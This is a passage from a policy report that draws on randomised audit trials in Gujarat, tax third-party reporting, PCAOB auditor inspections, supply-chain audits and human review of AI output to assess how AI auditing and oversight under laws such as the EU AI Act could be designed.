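The trial tested the four parts only as a package, because 473 plants were too few to test each one separately. It therefore does not show that ending payment by the auditee would be enough. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on each other. Without back-checks, an auditor on a generous fixed fee could keep the money without doing the work, or share it with the plant. Without random assignment, auditors would still have a reason to be lenient, even with back-checks, since plants would choose whom to hire. And an assigned auditor whose fee did not cover the cost of sampling would struggle to sample properly. In the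 honesty condition, assignment and central pay reduce the gain from lying, while back-checks and accuracy pay increase the expected loss.

Accuracy pay and back-checks may each have had a separate effect. When accuracy pay began, the pollution that auditors reported rose by about a quarter of a standard deviation under the new system, with no similar rise under the old one. Auditors at old-system plants also became more accurate after a surprise back-check, presumably because they realised there might be another. Neither comparison was randomised, so both are weaker evidence than the main result.

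Auditors already reported more honestly in the first year, when they knew about the back-checks but nobody had specified a penalty for failing one. They may have feared losing their place in the scheme or their certification. An explicit fine is apparently not always necessary if auditors have something to lose and believe that somebody is comparing the numbers.

After the study, Gujarat put only some of the proposed audit reforms into effect. J-PAL's *Gujarat adopts reforms after impact study shows they reduce pollution* describes new guidelines that require both random assignment of auditors and checks on their work. But 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019) found that only random assignment and fixed fees had taken effect. These began in January 2015, three years after the regulator's leadership approved the changes, which also needed the High Court's agreement.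 As of 2019, officials still reviewed auditors' reports instead of sending anyone to repeat the readings. A former official said that the regulator had adopted the suggestions that were "practicable" and kept the rest for later. 3ie suggests that a lack of money or staff, or the influence of existing auditors, may have held back the on-site checks.

So Gujarat ran an untested combination for at least four years. Two other states, Odisha and Andhra Pradesh, considered the scheme but kept self-certification, partly because they had no existing auditors to build on. India's national rules have since also provided for random assignment, according to Policy Circle's *Environment Audit Rules 2025*, though Law and Other Things' *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025* criticises gaps in transparency and in who has authority over what.

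Cost was probably not a good reason to leave out the back-checks. Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the whole package cost about $1,300 per plant and brought benefits of $7,300, although the benefit figure depends on strong assumptions about the damage pollution does. They also caution that two years may be too short to reveal the scheme's weaknesses, since back-checkers could eventually collude with the auditors.

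### More inspections, little less pollution

A regulator could also do without private auditors and send its own inspectors more often. The same team tested this in Gujarat during the same period. J-PAL's *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* describes how the researchers assigned 481 of 960 highly polluting plants to receive extra inspections and kept the other 479 for comparison. Each plant in the first group was due one inspection at the start of the year and had a 66% chance of another in each later quarter, or about three a year in all. This more than doubled the number of inspections. The regulator had to allocate the extra inspections at random.

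Compliance improved only slightly. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) attributes this to poor targeting. When the regulator chose which plants to inspect, it visited half of them less than once a year and those it expected to pollute most up to ten times. Random visits mostly reached plants that were compliant or only moderately over the limit, and the regulator seldom punished such plants. The researchers also fitted a model of the regulator's choices to the trial data. In their simulations, inspections chosen by the regulator reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones.

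That gives limited support for letting experienced officials decide where to look, because the regulator had poor information about which plants were dirty. Better monitoring would have reduced emissions further. *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, a separate analysis of US workplace safety inspections, estimated that the safety agency could prevent 66% more injuries at the workplaces it inspects, at no extra cost, by using machine learning to choose them. This estimate also comes from a simulation, not from results an agency has achieved.

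In the two Gujarat trials, random back-checks of auditors were part of a package that worked, while random inspections of factories accomplished little. Back-checks work because auditors don't know which plants the colleges will revisit. An auditor who knew could be honest at those plants and lie at the others. Inspections reduced pollution mainly when they found a violation serious enough for the regulator to punish, and random visits rarely found one. An authority that oversees thousands of hiring tools under the AI Act would therefore do better to check private assessors at random and send its own staff where complaints and incident reports suggest problems. It should still inspect some companies at random, to find problems nobody has reported and to provide the cover for whistleblowers that Chassang and Padró i Miquel recommend.

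### Reports that somebody else can contradict

Checking an auditor's report requires someone to measure again. Tax authorities can check a figure more cheaply by collecting it from two parties and comparing the answers. *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?* (Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues, 2011) measured the effect of this method in Denmark with a sample of over 40,000 taxpayers. The tax authority thoroughly audited a random half of them and did not audit the rest. The following year, it sent letters threatening an audit to a random selection from both groups.

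The 2010 working-paper version, *Unwilling or unable to cheat?*, put evasion at 0.3% for income that a third party also reports, such as wages that an employer declares, and 37% for income that only the taxpayer reports. Third parties reported about 95% of income. On those figures, the remaining 5% accounted for nearly nine-tenths of all evasion. NBER's *Evidence from a Tax Audit Experiment in Denmark* also found low evasion across different types of third-party-reported income, ranging from 0.2% to 0.9%. The threatening letters raised self-reported income but had no effect on third-party-reported income, where there was little evasion to correct.

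The experiment randomised the audits and letters, but not whose income was also reported by someone else. People with a lot of self-reported income, such as the self-employed, may differ from employees in other ways. Even so, a gap between 0.3% and 37% is too wide for character alone to explain, and the paper concludes that most Danes who don't cheat are unable to, whether or not they are willing.

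*No Taxation without Information* (Pomeranz, 2015) studied Chile's value-added tax, which gives companies a motive to report on each other. A firm pays the tax on its sales minus its purchases, so it wants a receipt for everything it buys, and that receipt documents the supplier's sale. The buyer wants to overstate the amount and the seller wants to understate it, so they can't both gain by agreeing on a false figure. The paper trail ends at the final sale, because a shopper has no value-added tax bill to reduce and so no reason to ask for a receipt.

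Two randomised experiments, covering more than 445,000 firms in total, tested whether this trail deters evasion. In the larger one, the tax authority told over 100,000 firms by letter that an audit had become more likely. Tax payments rose much less on sales between firms than on sales to consumers, which suggests that firms had been cheating less where a receipt existed. In the other, the authority told half of a group of suspected evaders that they would be audited. Those firms' suppliers started paying more tax but their customers did not, as one would expect if firms feared being caught through their customers' records.

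The receipts deterred evasion even though the authority rarely saw them. Most firms kept handwritten books, and officials could compare two firms' records only during an audit. Pomeranz therefore considers the usual term "self-enforcement" misleading. Among the suspected evaders, receipts alone had not made suppliers pay in full until an audit became likely.

AI law already requires two parties to report some incidents, so an authority could compare their reports. US hospitals must tell both FDA and the manufacturer about any death that a device may have caused, and EU employers must tell both the authority and the provider about serious incidents with a hiring tool. The authority could therefore notice if the manufacturer or provider failed to report. The law requires no such pair of reports for a malfunction that a radiologist catches before it causes harm.

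But deployers have much less motive to report incidents than buyers in Chile have to ask for receipts. A receipt saves the buyer tax, whereas a hospital or employer that reports an incident saves nothing and may invite questions about its own conduct. Lawmakers could supply a motive, for example by reducing the liability of deployers that report promptly. The Chilean result also suggests that auditing deployers might make providers more careful, if the deployers' logs are detailed enough to contradict the providers' claims. Rejected job applicants are like the shopper at the end of the trail, because they have no record of how the tool ranked them.

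### People who check an AI's output

In many chains of AI oversight, the last check is a person who sees the system's output and can overrule it. According to *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), this person can catch errors only if the errors are detectable, the person is able to recognise them, and the available intervention works. The paper also distinguishes real-time oversight of single outputs from systemic oversight of many outputs. A recruiter who carefully checks one shortlist at a time may still miss a bias that appears only across thousands of applicants.

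Experiments have concentrated on automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's answer without checking it enough. Bauer cites a crossover trial by Wang and colleagues (2023), in which 40 clinicians looked for torn knee ligaments on MRI scans both with and without AI. AI assistance raised their accuracy from 87.2% to 96.4%. Automation bias accounted for 45.5% of the errors they made with it, or about 1.6% of all assisted diagnoses, much less than the share the assistance corrected. The bias affected clinicians at every level of expertise. Wang and colleagues estimated that withholding the AI's answer where it was most likely to mislead would remove about two-fifths of the bias.

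Those clinicians worked with a system that was usually right. Qazi and colleagues (2025), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, tested what happens when it is often wrong. They gave 44 physicians six written cases with recommendations from a chatbot. For half of the physicians, the recommendations in three cases contained planted errors. Diagnostic scores averaged 73% in that group and 85% in the other. All of the physicians had taken 20 hours of training in AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. The trial had no untrained group, so it can't show whether the training helped, but a large gap remained despite it. That gap matters for the AI Act, which requires deployers to assign oversight to trained people. As Bauer points out, an authority can observe that someone received training, but this is poor evidence that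 they can spot a mistake.

Adding a person does not reliably improve on AI alone. In *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 106 experiments and found that people and AI together did worse on average than the better of the two alone. Human review may still be useful, because an average score counts every error equally, and a reviewer may be there to stop the few that would be disastrous.

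The research most relevant to designing a chain tests whether accountability makes reviewers more careful. *Accountability and Automation Bias* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 2000) found that students in a simulated flight task made fewer automation errors when told they would have to justify their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions than when they were not held accountable. But *Automation Bias* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1998) found no significant effect from imposing accountability on professional pilots. Pilots who already felt personally accountable did check the automation more and make fewer errors, though this was a correlation that the experiment had not set out to test.

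One explanation is that professionals already feel accountable, so being held accountable by an experimenter adds little. If so, naming a reviewer will help most in routine work that nobody has felt responsible for. It will help less in a hospital, where staff already feel responsible, and not at all where the reviewer has no time to check. For example, someone who approves three hundred loan-servicing proposals in an eight-hour day has about a minute and a half for each, whatever the consequences of a mistake.

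Extra work can also discourage people from finding faults. In *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), 2,784 people checked AI suggestions in a labelling task. People who were sceptical of AI caught more errors than enthusiasts. When participants had to correct the errors they flagged, they engaged less and accepted more wrong suggestions. A company that makes reviewers write up and repair every fault they find may therefore hear of fewer faults. It may be better to let reviewers flag a problem with one click and have somebody else fix it.

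Employers control the queue of outputs, so they can test reviewers by planting some outputs with known errors and counting how many the reviewer stops, as airport authorities do with images of bombs. Regulators could hardly test the auditors of a frontier model this way. The catch rate would be better evidence of a reviewer's ability than a training certificate, and a market surveillance authority could ask to see it. Planted errors should be rare enough that reviewers don't learn to expect them. The method suits tasks with a right answer, such as finding a torn ligament, better than decisions about whom to shortlist.

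### Applying the audit results to AI

The Gujarat trial depended on evidence that AI auditing often lacks. The law set a numerical limit for each pollutant, and auditors and back-checkers measured the pollutant with the same equipment at the same chimney or drain. Some parts of an AI audit can be checked in a similar way. A second auditor can rerun a benchmark on a preserved copy of the model, check whether logs go back six months, or confirm that a promised safeguard is switched on. If the system is sold to the public, a back-checker can also buy ordinary access and repeat the first auditor's tests as an anonymous customer, which is about as close to an unannounced visit as AI auditing can get.

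A finding that a model's risks are acceptable has no reading that a back-check could repeat, and honest auditors can disagree about it. Paying auditors for accuracy would then reward them for guessing what their colleagues will conclude. A back-check could at least examine whether the auditor did the work, by comparing the tests in the report with records of what the auditor ran. That would catch auditors who write down a safe answer without measuring, which was a large part of the problem in Gujarat.

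The number of audits also matters when auditors are paid for accuracy. The Gujarat pay formula averaged errors across nine measures of air and water pollution, so one odd reading made little difference. In the second year, when accuracy pay applied, 27 audit firms worked under the new system, enough to rank against each other. Only a few companies count as large frontier developers, so an auditor might do one or two such audits a year, and a single disputed result could decide its ranking. Accuracy pay is more practical for hiring tools and credit-scoring systems, which could supply enough audits to average out mistakes.

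Random assignment also needs a supply of interchangeable auditors. More auditors volunteered for the Gujarat scheme than it could use, whereas few organisations can evaluate a frontier model, and some of them have already worked for the developers. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where an auditor needs time to learn a client's business, as in financial audit. A public body could assign each developer an auditor for two or three years. The developer would be unable to replace a strict auditor during that time, and a new auditor would not have to learn the developer's business every year.

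The largest difference may be in enforcement after the audit. In the year before the Gujarat trial, the regulator cut off the electricity or water of about one plant in ten in the sample, so owners had reason to care what an honest auditor would write. The EU's AI Office, by contrast, had reported no fines or orders by early December 2026. If developers come to expect no penalty for a bad audit result, the Gujarat package could make AI audit reports more truthful without making the systems any safer. In Gujarat, reports on plants only slightly over the limit became more truthful, but those plants did not pollute less.

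## Records from financial, supply-chain and public audit

The Gujarat trial lasted two years. Audits of company accounts, supplier factories and government agencies have gone on for much longer, so their records show how auditors behave once oversight is routine. Because these auditors were not assigned at random, the best studies rely on companies that escaped oversight for reasons unrelated to their conduct.

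### How the PCAOB inspects auditors

The US Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) in 2002, after accounting scandals at Enron and other companies. Until then, auditors had reviewed each other. The PCAOB is a non-profit that oversees the auditors of companies listed in the US, and it is the model for the "auditor of auditors" that Brundage and colleagues propose for AI. It answers to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which appoints its board and approves its budget.

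PCAOB inspectors visit audit firms every year if they have more than 100 listed clients, and at least once every three years if they have fewer. They examine a selection of the firm's audits and review its quality control. The most serious findings, listed in Part I.A of a public report, are that the firm signed its opinion without enough evidence to support it. The client's accounts may still be correct. The Center for Audit Quality's *PCAOB Inspection Reports*, a guide from an industry body, notes that only one of the 312 audits reviewed in 2025 led to a restatement, a published correction of the accounts.

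InsuranceNewsNet's *PCAOB International Inspections* explains that the PCAOB keeps its criticism of a firm's quality control private if the firm fixes the defects within a year of the report, and publishes it if the firm does not.

### Whether inspections improve audits

US data alone can hardly show whether inspection improves audit quality, because every auditor of a listed company became subject to inspection while other parts of the same 2002 law were taking effect. *Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?* (Lamoreaux, 2016) instead compares foreign companies listed in the US. Their auditors are also subject to PCAOB inspection, but some governments refused to let its inspectors in.

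Auditors open to inspection warned more often than other auditors that a client might not survive, and more often reported serious weaknesses in clients' financial controls. Their clients also showed fewer signs of manipulating earnings. The two groups of auditors had not differed observably before inspections began, and the effect appeared in countries with and without a local audit regulator. The main weakness is that governments decided whether to admit the inspectors, and those that did may also have been tightening financial regulation in other ways.

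Song (2012), in *PCAOB International Inspection and Audit Quality*, made a similar comparison with 402 companies whose auditors the PCAOB could not inspect. These companies had higher abnormal accruals, the part of reported profit that a company's cash flows and ordinary business do not explain. When they were in financial distress, their auditors were also less likely to warn that they might not survive. Song then followed clients of inspected auditors over time and found that accruals fell after the first inspection. The benefits were concentrated among clients of the four largest audit firms, in common-law countries, and where the PCAOB inspected jointly with local authorities.

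DeFond and Lennox (2015), in *Do PCAOB Inspections Improve the Quality of Internal Control Audits?*, found that when inspectors reported more faults in audits of clients' internal controls, auditors responded by issuing more adverse opinions on those controls. The extra adverse opinions went to clients whose controls warranted them, so the auditors had become better at finding problems, not just more cautious.

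Investors also seem to have trusted reported earnings more after PCAOB inspections began. In *Public Oversight and Reporting Credibility*, Gipper, Leuz and Maffett (2019) measured how far share prices moved in the three days around an earnings announcement, for a given gap between actual and forecast earnings. A bigger move suggests more trust in the reported numbers. These moves grew by almost 20% relative to those of foreign companies whose auditors the PCAOB was not yet inspecting.

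Other reforms of 2002 could have produced some of that increase. But the PCAOB took three years to reach all the smaller US audit firms, so Gipper and colleagues could compare firms it had already inspected with firms still waiting. Investors' response rose in that comparison too, when few other parts of the law were taking effect. Two of the three economists had held research or advisory posts at the PCAOB, though it did not fund the study. A larger response shows only that investors believed the accounts more, and they could be wrong.

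Two later studies extend the comparison abroad. *Audit Regulation and Cost of Equity Capital* uses the different dates on which governments admitted PCAOB inspectors and finds that affected companies could raise capital more cheaply afterwards, especially those whose own governance was weaker. In *Real Effects of Financial Reporting Quality and Credibility*, Shroff finds that reporting by non-US companies outside the PCAOB's rules improved after the PCAOB inspected an auditor they shared with companies subject to those rules. Inspections apparently change how an audit firm works in general, so an overseer of AI auditors might improve even audits it has no power to examine.

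Hanlon and Shroff (2022), in *Insights into auditor public oversight boards*, surveyed 170 inspectors in 20 countries, and a large majority believed that auditors often change their procedures after an inspection. The inspectors thought auditors did so to avoid public criticism and enforcement, though some thought auditors cared more about low fees than about quality. Inspectors have an obvious reason to think well of inspections, but University of Amsterdam's *Auditing the auditors*, an international study of oversight boards between 2000 and 2019, also reports that audits improved after countries set up such boards. It provides some evidence that publishing findings and having enforcement powers explain the improvement.

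None of these studies is an experiment, but they cover different countries, use different measures, and do not all share the same weakness. Together they make it likely that overseeing auditors improves audits, but they are much weaker evidence of how large the improvement is.

Governments can also make inspection a condition of access to a market. China first gave the PCAOB full access to inspect audit firms in 2022. PCAOB (2022) credited this to a 2020 US law that threatened to remove companies from US exchanges if the PCAOB could not inspect their auditors. The first inspections in mainland China and Hong Kong covered eight audits at two firms. The PCAOB called the rate of serious deficiencies at both firms unacceptable, though eight audits are too few to estimate a general rate.

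### Predictable targets and falling fault rates

The PCAOB keeps secret which audits it chooses to inspect, but outsiders can partly predict its choices. George Mason University's *Peeking behind the PCAOB's curtain* (2025) describes how Min Shen and three colleagues used public logs to see which companies' filings PCAOB computers had opened between 2007 and 2016. The inspectors opened the largest companies' filings almost every year. They also tended to look when a company replaced its chief financial officer or left one of the four largest audit firms for a smaller one. A model using only public information came close to predicting these searches.

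The PCAOB examines as few as 2% of audits in a year at the firms it inspects annually. If every audit had that chance of inspection, and inspectors always recognised a false report, the honesty condition would require an auditor to lose at least 50 times what a false report brings in. In practice the chances are very unequal. Apple's auditor expects an inspection, while the auditor of an unremarkable mid-sized company can be fairly confident of avoiding one, though not certain, because the PCAOB picks some audits at random. Between 2015 and 2017, KPMG learned in advance which audits had been selected, by obtaining confidential information from former PCAOB staff who had joined the firm or wanted to.

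The predictability of inspections matters because auditors act on it. In *Do Audit Firms' Internal Inspection Programs Have Teeth?*, Aobdia and Petacchi studied large audit firms' reviews of their own work. Partners could predict when a review would come and which audit it would cover, and their teams put extra effort into that audit. After a good result, effort fell back to its earlier level. The quality of clients' financial reports did not change.

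An overseer of frontier AI auditors could not hide its targets in the same way, because there are only a few large developers and it would probably review an audit of each one every year. It could still keep secret which of the auditor's tests it would repeat.

The PCAOB's latest results show how hard it is to judge an overseer by its own statistics. At the four largest firms, the share of inspected audits with a Part I.A deficiency fell from 26% in 2023 to 20% in 2024 and 8% in 2025. *Big Four Firms Show Significant Improvement in PCAOB Audit Inspection Results* (Flook, 2026) gives 2025 rates of 5% at both Deloitte and Ernst & Young, 9% at PricewaterhouseCoopers and 13% at KPMG. The next two firms, BDO and Grant Thornton, had rates of 34% and 33%.

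CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026) questions whether better auditing explains all of this drop. It calculates that earlier trends would have produced a rate of 14% to 17% in 2025, and that the probability of so large a drop occurring by chance was 1 in 14,000. Meanwhile, the SEC had replaced all but one of the PCAOB's board members and cut the PCAOB's budget and staff. An audit firm can privately ask the board to change a draft report and then ask the SEC to review the final one. The four firms' 2025 inspection reports were dated over a nine-week span, while the previous year's all had the same date. The spread might mean that some firms contested their findings.

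The article describes this as speculation. It also criticizes the PCAOB for not having published an analysis of the improvement, but the PCAOB's *All Updates and News Releases* (2026) lists a staff update on the 2025 inspections, dated 22 October, six weeks after the article appeared. Inspectors choose many audits because of their risk, so the mix of audits inspected can change from year to year. The falling rate is consistent with both better audits and more lenient inspectors. Later restatements would be a more independent test, but so few audits lead to a restatement that a clear answer could take years.

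The PCAOB is still operating, but with fewer resources. Its *Statement in Support of the Board’s 2026 Budget* set spending at $362.1 million, 9.4% below the 2025 budget, and planned to cut staff from 864 to 817. *PCAOB approves five-year strategy and $350m budget for 2027* (Umesh, 2026) reports that the board has approved $350 million for 2027, subject to SEC approval. Cornerstone Research's *Executive Summary of Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) Enforcement Activity* counts 37 enforcement actions in 2025, down 27% from 2024. In November 2026 the PCAOB set up five specialised enforcement units and warned 97 delinquent audit firms that they would soon lose their registration. An "auditor of auditors" for AI would face the same kind of pressure if one political body controlled both its board and its budget.

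### Who pays and who audits

Companies that buy from factories abroad often hire auditors to check working conditions there. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) analysed nearly 17,000 such audits. Auditors reported fewer violations when the factory paid for the audit than when someone else did. They also reported fewer when a member of the audit team had audited the factory before, when the team had less experience or training, and when the team was all male.

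Unlike the Gujarat researchers, Short and colleagues had no back-checks to show how many violations each factory had. They adjusted for measured differences between factories, but a factory that volunteers to pay may be better run in unmeasured ways. A returning auditor might also find fewer violations because the factory fixed those found on the last visit. Still, the result on payment agrees with the Gujarat trial, which could not isolate the effect of the fee.

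The finding about returning auditors concerns individuals, not audit firms. It suggests that keeping the same firm for several years but changing the people on its team could limit familiarity while preserving what the firm has learned about a complicated AI system.

Vehicle testing helps separate the effect of choosing a tester from the effect of paying one, because drivers pay whichever station they use. In *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013) studied 28 million emissions tests at more than 11,000 stations in New York State. Stations with more competitors nearby passed more vehicles and were more likely to lose a customer whose vehicle they failed. The state limited what stations could charge, so leniency was one of the few ways to compete.

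Leniency is a more convincing explanation for high pass rates in places with many stations than a difference in cars, because drivers were more likely to leave a strict station when there were others nearby, and a difference in cars would not by itself cause that. Still, these places may have different cars and drivers, and a high pass rate does not prove that a particular pass was false.

The New York result is a problem for Hadfield and Clark's regulatory markets, in which developers choose among competing private regulators. Competition would improve methods only if the government could detect a lenient regulator faster than developers could find one. The result also supports the Gujarat researchers' argument that changing who pays is not enough while companies still choose their auditor. Frontier developers have few auditors to choose from now, but finding a lenient one will become easier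 as the profession grows.

### Whether anyone acts on the findings

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal agencies for Congress. It can recommend changes but cannot order them. Under section 720 of title 31 of the US Code, the head of an agency must tell Congress and GAO within 180 days what the agency has done about a recommendation. GAO lists each recommendation in a public database and keeps checking until it can close the entry as implemented or not implemented. It also measures the share of recommendations that agencies have carried out after four years, which was 75% for fiscal year 2023, against a target of 80%.

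The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents, has no power to make rules. When it sends a recommendation to the Department of Transportation, section 1135 of title 49 requires the secretary to reply in writing within 90 days. The secretary must say whether the department will adopt all, part or none of it, and give a timetable for what it adopts and reasons for what it refuses. The NTSB publishes the exchange and grades the response as acceptable or unacceptable. It has long reported that recipients act on more than 80% of its recommendations.

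Meta's Oversight Board reviews the company's decisions about posts on its platforms. Just Security's *AI Needs Accountability. We Can't Rely on Companies and Governments Alone* (2026), by one of the board's founding members, explains that the board's rulings on individual cases bind Meta but its policy recommendations do not. Meta has promised to answer recommendations publicly within 60 days. A board committee tracks what Meta then does and publishes an assessment. Only Meta contributes to the trust that funds the board, and no regulator enforces either the rulings or the promise to reply.

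| Finding | Deadline | What the recipient owes | If it does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAO recommendation | 180 days, by law | A statement of what it has done | The entry stays open and Congress may press the agency |
| NTSB recommendation to the Department of Transportation | 90 days, by law | A timetable or reasons for refusing | The NTSB publishes a poor grade |
| NTSB recommendation to a company | None in law | Nothing | The NTSB publishes a poor grade |
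| PCAOB criticism of quality control | One year | A repair | The PCAOB publishes the criticism |
| Meta's Oversight Board recommendation | 60 days, by Meta's own promise | A public answer | The board publishes its assessment |

Requiring a reply by a deadline makes a finding harder to ignore, and a refusal with reasons gives legislators and journalists something to challenge. But the requirement does not force anyone to carry out the recommendation. After a train collision in Darien, Connecticut, in 1969, the NTSB began to call for automatic systems that stop a train when its driver makes a mistake. Congress did not require these expensive systems until 2008, after a collision in California killed 25 people, and railways finished installing them in 2020.

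The success rates can't show how much a reply deadline helps, because GAO counts what agencies have done after four years, while the NTSB's figure covers its whole history. Comparing the NTSB's results for the department with those for companies, which have no legal duty to answer, seems better but is still limited by differences in what the NTSB recommends. The department may be asked to write a new regulation and a company to revise a manual, so they would probably act at different rates even if both had 90 days to reply.

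Overall rates also don't show which recommendations succeed. Suppose an auditor makes 80 easy recommendations and 20 hard ones, and the agency carries out 90% of the easy ones but only 10% of the hard ones. The overall rate is 74%, close to GAO's figure. An auditor can raise the rate by no longer making hard recommendations. Some of the successes may also be changes the agency had already planned.

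A recommendation can be marked "closed" even if the problem hasn't been fixed. The NTSB can close one because the recipient refused it, a later one replaced it, or circumstances made it irrelevant. GAO may mark one "implemented" once an agency has issued the guidance GAO asked for, even if the problem remains. Meta's Oversight Board usefully separates recommendations that Meta has shown with published information that it carried out from those Meta only says it carried out.

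AI authorities could easily adopt a reply deadline. California's Office of Emergency Services has no power under SB 53 to order a correction, but a rule that developers must answer its questions within 90 days would at least put a refusal on record. The office would then need to retest the system before closing an item, much sooner than GAO's four years. After four years, a developer will have replaced its model several times, and the office could close a finding about a missing safeguard as out of date even though the new model lacks it too.

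## Who can see what along an AI supply chain

A deadline for replying to a finding helps only if the finding reaches a company that can see the fault and repair it. With AI, that company may be several contracts away from the one the law requires to report. The Canadian firm behind the hiring tool might rent its model through a cloud platform from a developer that bought training data from a labelling company. If the labellers treated career breaks as a bad sign, the supermarket might notice the effect on its shortlists but could not trace the cause.

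### The accountability horizon

Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023), in *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains*, use the term "accountability horizon" for the point in a supply chain past which a company cannot see. A company generally knows whom it deals with directly, and perhaps whom those companies deal with in turn. Beyond that, it may not know who is involved or where its data goes. A model developer cannot foresee most of the ways its customers, and their customers, will use the model, and the customers usually have no access to the model and little information about how the developer trained and tested it. Bovens's problem of many hands is that an outsider cannot work out who did what, but in these supply chains the participants cannot either.

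The chain can also change from one use to the next. A service that detects a face in a video may send the image to another company's recognition service, and a match may trigger an alert from a third company's system. A list of suppliers drawn up in advance would not reliably cover every case. If a company doesn't know whom it will have to answer to, it can't tell which records to keep.

Cobbe and colleagues conclude that risk management, on which the AI Act relies heavily, is arguably unsuited to such chains, because assessing a risk requires knowing how a system was built and where it will be used, and often nobody knows both. That goes a little too far, since the Canadian firm knows what its tool is for and can test whether the finished tool marks down career breaks without knowing anything about the labellers. The horizon hinders finding the cause of a fault, and so repairing it, more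 than it hinders noticing the fault.

Several measures could extend the view. Companies could track data as it passes between them, and AI services could check their customers' identity and purpose, as banks do. But such customer checks reveal only a step or two more. The EU's highest court has confirmed that people may ask which organisations received their personal data, yet a company that doesn't know can name only categories of recipient. The paper is conceptual and does not measure how far companies can actually see. (Some of its funding came from Microsoft, one of the cloud companies it criticises.)

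### Mapping the chain from public documents

In *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) tried to reconstruct the chain from outside. For each of 36 major model providers, including OpenAI, Alibaba and Mistral AI, a program searched Google month by month from November 2022 to October 2026 for news of partnerships, investments and other deals. A language model then extracted relationships between pairs of organisations from more than 13,000 documents. The resulting map covers about 9,700 organisations, or 4,520 after stricter filtering that removed those that seldom appear, among others.

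The researchers checked 50 of the extracted relationships by hand. They confirmed 45 in full and found one error, a deal recorded as proposed when it had already happened. They could not verify the other four, in some cases because the source page had disappeared.

The data can reveal dependencies that cross a company's horizon. One entry, for example, records that ByteDance reached OpenAI's models through a licence from Microsoft. The data also give a rough measure of how much the industry depends on a few companies:

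| Part of the supply chain | Companies | Relationships held by the most connected 10% | Equally connected companies that would give the same concentration |
|---|---|---|---|
| All relationships between companies | 3,677 | 80.0% | 51 |
| Chips and computing | 740 | 85.5% | 18 |
| Models | 1,204 | 84.6% | 28 |
| Data | 559 | 71.1% | 38 |

The last column is the inverse of the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, a standard measure of market concentration that sums the squares of the companies' shares. Chips and computing involve 740 companies but are as concentrated as if 18 companies shared all the relationships equally.

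Google, OpenAI, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Anthropic have the most ties to organisations outside their own cluster of partners, so a problem at any of them could spread widely. A flaw in one popular model could surface as scattered incidents at unconnected companies that report to different authorities. But a regulator that obtained good information from a few suppliers would learn about a large part of the market.

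These figures count relationships regardless of their value, so a small pilot project counts as much as a huge chip order. Cen and colleagues expect that revenue would show even higher concentration. But their search method probably inflates the figures, because every query named one of the 36 starting companies, so a deal between two small firms was unlikely to appear. They also conclude that concentration is rising, but the evidence is mixed. The share held by the top 10% has grown since late 2023, but so has the equivalent number of equal companies, which suggests that concentration is falling.

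The data leave out private deals and come mostly from sources in English. About 80% of the relationships, counted month by month, each rest on a single document. The data also don't show which version of a model is inside which product. An authority investigating the hiring tool could use them to decide whom to question, but not to trace the fault.

### Harm that separate audits miss

Knowing every supplier would still not reveal how their products behave together. Neumann and Singh (2026), in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*, argue that the parts of an AI system can reinforce or cancel each other's effects, so that harm arises from the combination. Their example is a mental health chatbot that a company provides for its staff:

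1. An employee types "I'm feeling overwhelmed".
2. A company database adds the employee's recent messages about deadlines and late-night work.
3. An AI service from another firm analyses the material and classifies it as a mental health crisis.
4. The company's server receives a crisis plan and passes it, with the context, to an openly available language model.
5. The model writes a therapeutic reply that fits the plan. A moment of stress has become a high-priority case with a formal report on file.

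Each part could have passed its own audit. The database retrieved the right messages. The crisis detector may have performed well in tests on statements about feelings but never been tested on a short remark surrounded by messages about work. The language model responded sensibly to the plan it was given. The fault lies in the connection between the database and the detector, which an auditor hired by either supplier would have had no reason to examine.

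Auditors could detect the problem by testing the whole chatbot, for instance by sending it ordinary complaints about work and counting how many led to a formal report. Neumann and Singh accept that such audits may detect the effect, but point out that the audits often cannot identify its cause. The paper uses the example as an illustration rather than testing it in an experiment, and doesn't estimate how often such harm occurs. The paper also isn't independent support for the accountability horizon, since Singh co-wrote both papers.

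The argument is still a good reason to put the main duty to assess a system on whoever assembles it, as the AI Act does, and to treat a clean audit of a foundation model as weak evidence about the products built on it. But testing every combination of components is unrealistic, since five components with four versions each can combine in 1,024 ways. An AI agent may also choose its tools only once it is running, so the combination that fails may not have existed at the time of the audit. Companies can test the most common combinations and log which components contributed to each output so that someone can reconstruct a failure later, although another company often holds those logs.

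### Gaps in the EU's rules

Two papers from the Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), a Brussels think tank, examine what the AI Act requires companies in a chain to tell each other. *The AI Act and Technological Neutrality* (Meyers, Schnurr and Larouche, 2025) found that developers of general-purpose models without systemic risk have no specific duty to monitor their models after release or to report serious incidents. The Act also does not require these developers and downstream companies to share information about serious incidents with each other.

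Suppose a bank's credit-scoring system uses the same model as the hiring tool and is found to penalise people with gaps in their employment. The system's provider must tell the authority, but it need not tell the model's developer unless a contract requires it. The developer, in turn, need not warn the Canadian firm. Meyers and colleagues suggest that lawmakers may have wanted to spare developers from monitoring all their customers' systems, and to leave that job to companies better able to tell whether the model was at fault. That is a fair reason not to require monitoring, but forwarding a warning takes far less work.

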